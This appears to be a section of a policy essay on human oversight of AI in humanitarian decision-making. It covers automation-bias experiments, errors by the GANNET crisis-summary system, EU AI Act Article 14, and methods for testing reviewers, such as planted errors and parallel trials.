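Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

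Training in AI may not prevent this. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, US military cadets were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making, though cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

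Warnings and explanations can also fail to stop people from following biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. One group decided alone, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both. The researchers told the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted. The third group still followed its AI's advice as often as the second group did.

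The fair AI reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer at a food agency may likewise approve a recommendation of food but question a recommendation of cash, bringing back the habits the AI was supposed to correct.

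The type of explanation probably matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. But in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, when the AI was wrong, people still picked the right legal provision in 74% of cases if it helped them evaluate the options, compared with 46% if it explained its answer conventionally.

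### Whether people and AI do better together

In a large trial in Kenya, clinicians often did not follow good advice from an LLM. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned about half of 103 clinicians to use an LLM that checked their notes and raised a red alert when it found a potentially serious mistake. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. But the clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 71.6%.

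Clinicians with the LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans, but 2.2% of their patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, compared with 2.0% for clinicians without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured the LLM but was compatible with no effect. According to Devex, an earlier study in the same network of clinics had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. An aid agency that judged an LLM by the quality of its proposals, without measuring whether families ate better, could miss a similar gap between the quality of plans and their results.

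Combining social workers' judgement with a predictive score worked well in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in the United States with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers had to decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that used past welfare records to predict how likely a child was to end up in foster care. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

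The social workers knew that the score came from a family's history, so they could concentrate on what it left out, such as what the caller had just reported. Someone who did not know this might have counted the family's history twice. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Grimon and Mills's simulations suggest that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have.

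This result is not typical. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It mostly covered older, non-generative systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI and almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in 2024. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

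So adding a human reviewer can make a good system worse. But results varied widely around the averages, and combinations did better where people and AI divided the work. To tell whether a reviewer helps, an agency also needs to know how well the AI does alone. It can measure that for questions about benefit rules, but not yet for the choice between cash and food.

### Propaganda, Cameroon and Gaza

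Data Friendly Space's GANNET SituationHub, which uses an LLM to retrieve relevant documents from a database and summarise them, has made several errors in real crises. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* gives the developer's own account of what went wrong.

After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, GANNET automatically took in government propaganda that looked and read like ordinary crisis updates, and it had no way to distinguish the two. The Myanmar Information Management Unit flagged the material during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff overrode the system to exclude it. The unit was well placed to notice because, according to UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake*, it had been using social media and news sites to map the likely damage while roads and communications were down.

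Mahanta and Johnson do not describe what the propaganda claimed or how long it stayed in the system. They write both that staff kept it out of the analysis meant to guide aid and that it entered analytical output before anyone caught it. Perhaps it reached a draft that reviewers corrected. If it had gone further, it could have misdirected aid, for example by falsely claiming that a rebel-held town needed nothing. Local fact-checkers might have caught such a claim, but International Media Support reported that several of their organisations were struggling to keep staff after US funding cuts.

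In another case, which Mahanta and Johnson describe in their discussion of Myanmar, GANNET cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon, because the system had stored and labelled the files wrongly. Like the sources that LLMs invented in GiveWell's tests, the citation would have looked correct to anyone who did not open the document. Mahanta and Johnson say that analysts report such errors to the technical team, but do not say who spotted this one or how.

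In the occupied Palestinian territory, GANNET repeatedly treated Gaza and the West Bank as one area. This hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented what people in the West Bank needed. For example, if 90% of 2 million people in one area and 30% of 3 million in another lack food, the combined figure is 54%, which describes neither area. The developers reconfigured the system to report by governorate, a smaller administrative area. Mahanta and Johnson say that analysts documented and reported recurring errors, but do not say who first noticed that the two areas were being merged.

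Some gaps were deliberate, because the developers decided not to name certain organisations to protect aid workers and their access. A reader who did not know about this policy could not tell whether the sources had failed to identify who blocked a convoy or GANNET had left the name out.

Mahanta and Johnson conclude that combining people and AI works. The cases show that people with local knowledge can catch errors a model misses. But the developers could describe only the errors that somebody had caught, and they do not estimate how many others went unnoticed.

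A government or an armed group can also mislead a model just by keeping surveyors and journalists out. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, reports that the places with the weakest data were sometimes the most vulnerable, and that models gave them risk scores that were too low. Utkar works for Omdena, an AI developer with little reason to exaggerate this fault. A blockade that stops both food and information could therefore lower a district's risk score.

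### When every agency uses the same model

An error by one analyst usually affects one agency, but an error in a shared model can affect every agency that uses it. Suppose ten agencies work in a region and each has a 20% chance of misdiagnosing the crisis. On average, two will be wrong whether or not they share a model. If they reach their conclusions independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all follow the same model, that chance is 20%, and there would be no disagreement between agencies that might prompt someone to recheck the diagnosis.

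Human experts are not fully independent either. They attend the same meetings and depend on the same donors, and the IPC's working groups undercount hunger across many countries. Using several LLMs would help only if they made different errors. Vaccaro and colleagues used one company's models to audit another's, but they caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. Two models did so in Zhang and colleagues' early trial.

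Agencies may also lose the skills they need to notice errors. Most experiments are too short to show this, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found growths fell from about 28% before the clinics introduced it to about 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. If IPC analysts spent several years approving a model's maps, they too would get less practice at weighing conflicting surveys, and might no longer recognise a bad map.

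### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

Human experts' reasoning can be hard to check too. Outsiders cannot tell how the IPC's working groups weighed conflicting surveys, and people can sincerely give reasons for a decision that were not their actual reasons. If an agency trusts an experienced expert because she has usually been right, it could trust a model on the same grounds, without understanding how either reached its conclusions. A record of forecasts checked against outcomes may even be a better reason for trust than an explanation, since an LLM can write a convincing defence of a wrong answer.

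This argument works where the same kind of decision comes up often and someone measures the result. River forecasting and sorting interviews into categories that experienced coders can check both meet these conditions. People who see results regularly also learn when to rely on a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that people tended to work better with AI when they received both explanations and feedback on outcomes.

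A short record of correct answers is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system has been right ten times out of ten, its true error rate could still be 26%, because a system with that error rate would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an agency would need 59 correct answers in a row. At two major food crises a year, that would take about 30 years, and developers replace their models every few months.

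Even a long record of accuracy is evidence of a model's reliability only while conditions stay the same. A model that has analysed news reports accurately for years can fail as soon as a government starts planting false ones, and an excellent record on droughts doesn't show that a model can analyse blockades reliably.

Agencies rarely have a record of whether they chose the right intervention. Even if families ate better after each of a hundred cash programmes, that would not show that cash was the right choice in any of them. Randomised trials can provide some of this evidence, but none of the trials in Vivalt's test of LLMs covered emergency relief.

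When an AI has no track record, people need reasons they can examine. Roelvink, Liem and Comes (2025), in *Responsibly developing data-driven models for humanitarian decision-making*, spent a year studying how the IPC might use models to update its analyses. They found that the usual ways of building models did not match what the IPC's analysts needed, and they want models that users can understand. For a blockaded town, an LLM could list the facts its recommendation depends on, so that staff can check by telephone whether the road is closed and the shops are empty.

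Staff would have to ask their own expert the same questions. Someone who has worked in aid for thirty years may have seen only a few famines, so her confidence that the town needs food may be no better tested than the LLM's.

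## What human oversight would need to remain

If an experienced aid worker's judgement about famines is as untested as an LLM's, agencies can't justify keeping people in charge just by claiming that people are more accurate, though they may have other reasons. People do some of the work around an AI system because it makes mistakes, and a better system would need less of this work. Other work depends on authority, consent or trust, which an AI does not gain by forecasting well.

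### Checking sources and approving decisions

Human checking of sources mostly makes up for AI's present weaknesses. GANNET took in government propaganda because it could not distinguish propaganda from crisis reports. A more capable LLM could compare the same claims with satellite images and local posts, probably more thoroughly than a tired analyst. But it could not use information that nobody had collected. Someone has to ask the traders in a blockaded town what they have in stock, and some traders will talk only to a person they know. As AI improves, staff could spend less time looking for mistakes in documents and more time collecting the few facts a recommendation depends on.

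Whether a person should approve each decision depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, corrects half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overrules 2% of the right ones:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

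If e is the AI's error rate, the review reduces errors when

e × 0.5 > (1 − e) × 0.02, so e > 3.8%

The same reviewer removes over 40% of a poor system's errors but more than doubles the number of errors from a good one. These rates are invented, and real rates would vary with the system. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice when it fails. A reviewer might therefore catch fewer than half of a good system's errors. Reviewers can do better if they overrule the AI only when they have information it lacks, as the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have done.

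People would need to keep the power to stop a programme even if AI forecasts better than they do. An agency may have to stop cash payments because gunmen are robbing recipients, or because the townspeople want the payments to end. Software might detect the robberies sooner than staff and pause the payments, but someone must still be able to shut down the software, even when it reports no problems.

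### Aims, appeals, access and blame

A far better AI might predict how people in Ghana and Kenya would answer a survey about the value of saving a life, but a funder's board would still have to decide whether it should be bound by those answers. People may decide such things badly. A food agency's attachment to providing food, for example, is also an aim that people set. Recipients of aid currently have the least control over its aims. Boards answer to trustees and governments answer to taxpayers, and recipients can rarely dismiss either. Even if people should keep control over aims, it is still an open question which people should have it.

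Appeals can correct facts or challenge a rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the failures that led Nowak to forbid AllotNet from rejecting anyone. Robodebt spread people's annual income evenly over the year, then demanded money back from benefit claimants whose fortnightly reports did not match the average. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could see the mistake at once. An LLM could process such an appeal in the claimant's own language and correct the record within minutes. But the averaging rule itself was wrong, and claimants who object to a rule need to reach someone who can change it.

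Negotiating access depends on what the other side will accept. In *Trying to square the circle*, an account of the AI policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Devidal (2024) warns that an agency's choice of AI and its supplier can affect how communities and warring parties see the agency. An LLM can help a negotiator prepare by summarising earlier deals and suggesting terms. But a commander asked to open a road will also want to know who guarantees that the lorries carry only food. Armed groups might one day accept that guarantee from software, so the need for a person to give it depends more on their attitudes than on any limit of AI.

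An agency can be held responsible for harm even if nobody reviewed the decision that caused it, just as a bus company is liable for faulty brakes that its driver could not have noticed. People who were harmed need someone who can admit the mistake, compensate them and change the system. *Humanitarian AId?* (Spencer, 2024) recommends that each agency name a person accountable for managing an AI system's risks. That person would need the power to refuse to buy the system or to withdraw it.

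Mahanta and Johnson argue that when people make the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement. This view is convenient for developers but can be unfair to reviewers. If an analyst approves a GANNET summary containing facts from a mislabelled file about Cameroon, the people who stored and labelled the file had more control over the error than she did.

### What European law requires

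The most detailed legal rule on oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission with amendments up to 27 July 2026, applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
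- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The article has no two-person rule for decisions about benefits.

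These duties do not yet bind anyone. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it.

The high-risk category closest to aid is point 5(a) of Annex III to the EU AI Act. It covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance or to grant, cut, withdraw or reclaim it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly in some respects, including systems that rank eligible people for a scarce service or advise a caseworker on an individual's claim. They also count a private body as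 a public authority if the law gives it special powers to provide a public service. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

But little humanitarian work falls under point 5(a). Nowak reads it as covering a charity that ranks households for its own programme only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. A charity spending a European government's grant is a harder case, because the government pays but the charity may choose the recipients. The draft guidelines' examples of assistance, such as sickness benefit and minimum income, come from domestic welfare systems, so it is uncertain whether cash for families abroad would count even if a European ministry paid it directly.

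Choosing between cash and food for a whole district appears to fall outside point 5(a), because it does not involve assessing any individual's eligibility. Flood forecasting probably falls outside Annex III too, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists disaster forecasting among the uses that the rules on emergency dispatch do not cover. Those rules do cover a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews, even if staff make the decision. European law may therefore require careful oversight of software that ranks families for a €50 benefit, but not of an LLM that advises a charity on how to feed a town.

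Where Article 14 does apply, it may not prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer can warn caseworkers against relying too much on the system, but can't stop their employer from giving each of them 200 files a day.

### What agencies require of themselves

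The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. Devidal describes a precautionary approach: staff should use AI only if it can make a tangible improvement, and not if safeguards are missing or it would weaken the organisation's direct contact with people. Staff must be able to explain at least when, why and how they use AI. Qualified professionals should review each tool regularly, and people affected by it should have a working complaints process and an alternative that does not rely on AI. The ICRC's Digital Governance Board oversees compliance. Devidal acknowledges that the policy is "aspirational".

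In an ICRC speech, *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, Staehelin (2025) said that people must remain in control of decisions affecting lives, rights and dignity, however advanced AI becomes. In 2022, the heads of UN bodies endorsed ethical principles for AI that cover OCHA and the World Food Programme. These principles rule out leaving life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Neither commitment specifies how closely people must be involved, so a director could claim to be in control after approving every payment or after approving a set of rules once a year.

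Nowak's rule for AllotNet is more specific than these principles. The system may build a queue for a person to review, but it may not reject anyone by itself. Once the money runs out, though, a household far down the queue is in effect rejected. In Nowak's simulation of 400,000 households, the budget paid for help to 109,650, including only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest scores for need. The household ranked 281st for need got nothing because meeting its needs was expensive, while one ranked 221,544th was served because its small gap was cheap to close. A reviewer who started at the top of the queue and stopped when the budget ran out would never see the neediest of the families left without help. The rule protects people only if reviewers also examine some of the cases that the money will not reach.

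Data Friendly Space scales its review to the stakes. According to Mahanta and Johnson, analysts may check background information only for obvious errors, but should examine anything that directly informs policy or the allocation of resources much more thoroughly. Analysts and technical staff review such material together, often with local responders. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the stakes of a statement are not always obvious. For example, an agency's choice between sending cash and sending food may depend on a line in a background summary that says the road into a town is open. Reviewers should therefore identify the facts that would reverse a recommendation if they were wrong, and check them closely wherever they appear.

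### Whether people can do the checking

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. The requirement then falsely reassures the public. A government can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when the algorithm fails.

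The argument applies to much aid work. A reviewer who approves 1,000 households in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The agency could truthfully tell its donors that a person had approved every case, and they might then accept a system they would otherwise have questioned.

Human oversight is not the only safeguard in the EU AI Act. Under Article 14, it is meant especially for risks that persist after developers have met the Act's other requirements, which include standards for training data. This weakens the criticism that the law uses a human reviewer to excuse a bad system, but it does not show that the reviewer can deal with those risks.

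Human oversight can work. In Grimon and Mills's trial, social workers given a risk score reduced children's injuries, and they had information from the latest call that the score left out. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer with only 29 seconds to decide has the power to refuse but almost no access to the facts.

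Nowak accepts that oversight often fails but keeps the ban on automatic rejection as a limited safeguard. That is reasonable if the agency does not present the safeguard as proof that its decisions are sound.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before it adopts the system. He doesn't propose simply removing the reviewer, but his process would shift people's effort to questions they can discuss properly, such as what the system is for and whether the agency should have it. Aid agencies would also have to include recipients, because a public review in a donor country would not reach the people who bear the consequences.

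### Testing reviewers before relying on them

Reviewers need enough time to investigate and the authority to refuse without first proving the AI wrong. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a three-page memo, most reviewers will approve, so an agency could require the same short written reason for either decision. Mahanta and Johnson add that organisations that discourage staff from disagreeing with algorithms will get less accurate oversight.

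Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether the shops are open. She could call three traders and write down her own choice before reading the recommendation. The sources have to be varied. Tim Hoffine of FEWS NET told Button that systems built around one type of evidence break if that source disappears.

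An agency can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. Airports do this by projecting false images of weapons onto luggage scans. An aid agency could insert a forged ministry report or swap the figures for two districts, then remove every planted error before anyone acts on the analysis. It should also include correct recommendations that look odd, to measure how often reviewers overrule good advice.

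Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones get through. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real errors in the same month. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the total number is about

30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

so about 20 went unnoticed. The estimate is too low if the agency plants easy mistakes, such as misspelt place names, while the real ones are skilful propaganda. It also needs a large test. Catching 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, while catching 120 of 200 narrows the range to about 53% to 67%.

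Staff can keep their skills by doing some of the work unaided. IPC analysts might classify one district in ten without seeing the model's map. They would get practice at weighing conflicting surveys, and their classifications would provide a check on the model.

Before handing over any decisions, an agency can run the AI beside its experts without acting on the AI's output. Both would record their choices and forecasts in advance. This comparison costs little and works well for forecasts the agency can soon check, such as whether lorries will arrive or maize prices will rise. It does not show whether the AI or the experts choose interventions better, because the agency sees the results of only the option it funds.

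A development funder could learn more by drawing lots. Where its experts want a farming scheme and the AI wants cash, chance would determine whose choice the district gets. Such a trial needs many disagreements. Suppose districts' average results vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the funder wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the AI's choices and the experts'. For each side, it needs about

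2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 63 districts

or 126 disagreements in all. Few agencies could manage that alone, but a group of funders might. Drawing lots is acceptable only when nobody has good reason to think that one option is worse, so an agency should not do it with a town that is starving and has no food in its shops.

Agencies should publish their staff's and AI systems' forecasts, along with what actually happened. If the probabilities are accurate, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The record should include each time a reviewer overruled the AI, so that others can see whether overruling it helped. In a conflict, agencies may have to delay publication until armed groups can no longer exploit the information.

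### Cash or food for one town

Suppose fighting has left 50,000 people in a market town short of food. The road into town reopened five days ago. An agency with $3 million can deliver cash in three days or food in three weeks. An LLM recommends cash because the shops are refilling, but the cash will buy very little if the road closes again.

| Task | AI advises | AI decides subject to human review | AI decides alone |
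|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim and weights | The agency's board, after consulting residents | The same | The same, and the board also approves both responses and a spending limit in advance |
| Checking the market | Staff telephone traders before reading the advice | Staff check the facts that would reverse the AI's choice | Traders report their stocks to the AI, and staff later audit a sample |
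| Choosing cash or food | The country director | The AI, but the director has 24 hours to approve, change or stop the choice | The AI, and payments start at once |
| Stopping the programme | The director | The director | The director or a duty officer, who can also shut down the AI |
| Hearing appeals | A panel that includes residents | The same, with the power to reverse the AI's decision | The same, with the power to order changes to the AI's rules |
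| Keeping the road open | A negotiator known to both sides | The same | The same |
| Answering for harm | The agency, with the director responsible for the choice | The agency, with the director responsible for the review | The agency, with the board responsible for letting the AI act alone |

Now suppose the reports of refilled shops were false. If the AI only advises, the traders may tell staff the truth before the director chooses. If the director has 24 hours to review the AI's choice, the outcome depends on whether anyone thinks to check the shops. If the AI decides alone, residents receive money they cannot spend, and the agency may find out only from their complaints. The agency would then start the food convoy several days late.

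If the reports were true, the order would reverse, with the system acting alone delivering cash first and the director who wants several more opinions delivering it last.

### When checking costs too much

Oversight takes money from other uses. Devidal lists costs that agencies may overlook when hoping to save on labour, including AI experts, computing, training, staff time spent assessing safeguards, and the risk of depending on one supplier. A small charity might be unable to pay for tests with planted errors or a parallel trial. Several charities using the same system could share a team of reviewers, who would also see patterns of error that no single charity could.

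Delay can be more serious than the expense. Suppose that each day without aid in the town costs two lives, that the AI has a 10% chance of making the wrong choice, and that a wrong choice costs 60 lives. If the review would catch half of such mistakes, it saves an average of

0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 lives

so it is worth at most a day and a half of delay. A two-week review would cost 28 lives to save three. If the AI's chance of error fell to 2%, the review would save an average of 0.6 lives and justify only about seven hours. The calculation leaves out the occasions when a reviewer overrules a correct choice, which would shorten the acceptable delay further.

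An agency can avoid much of this delay by checking before the crisis, as it does when it sets triggers for floods. It can also start with a step that limits the loss if the AI is wrong. In the market town, it could pay one week's cash immediately and begin loading food while staff telephone the traders. If the shops are empty, the agency has wasted a week's money, but the convoy is already on its way.
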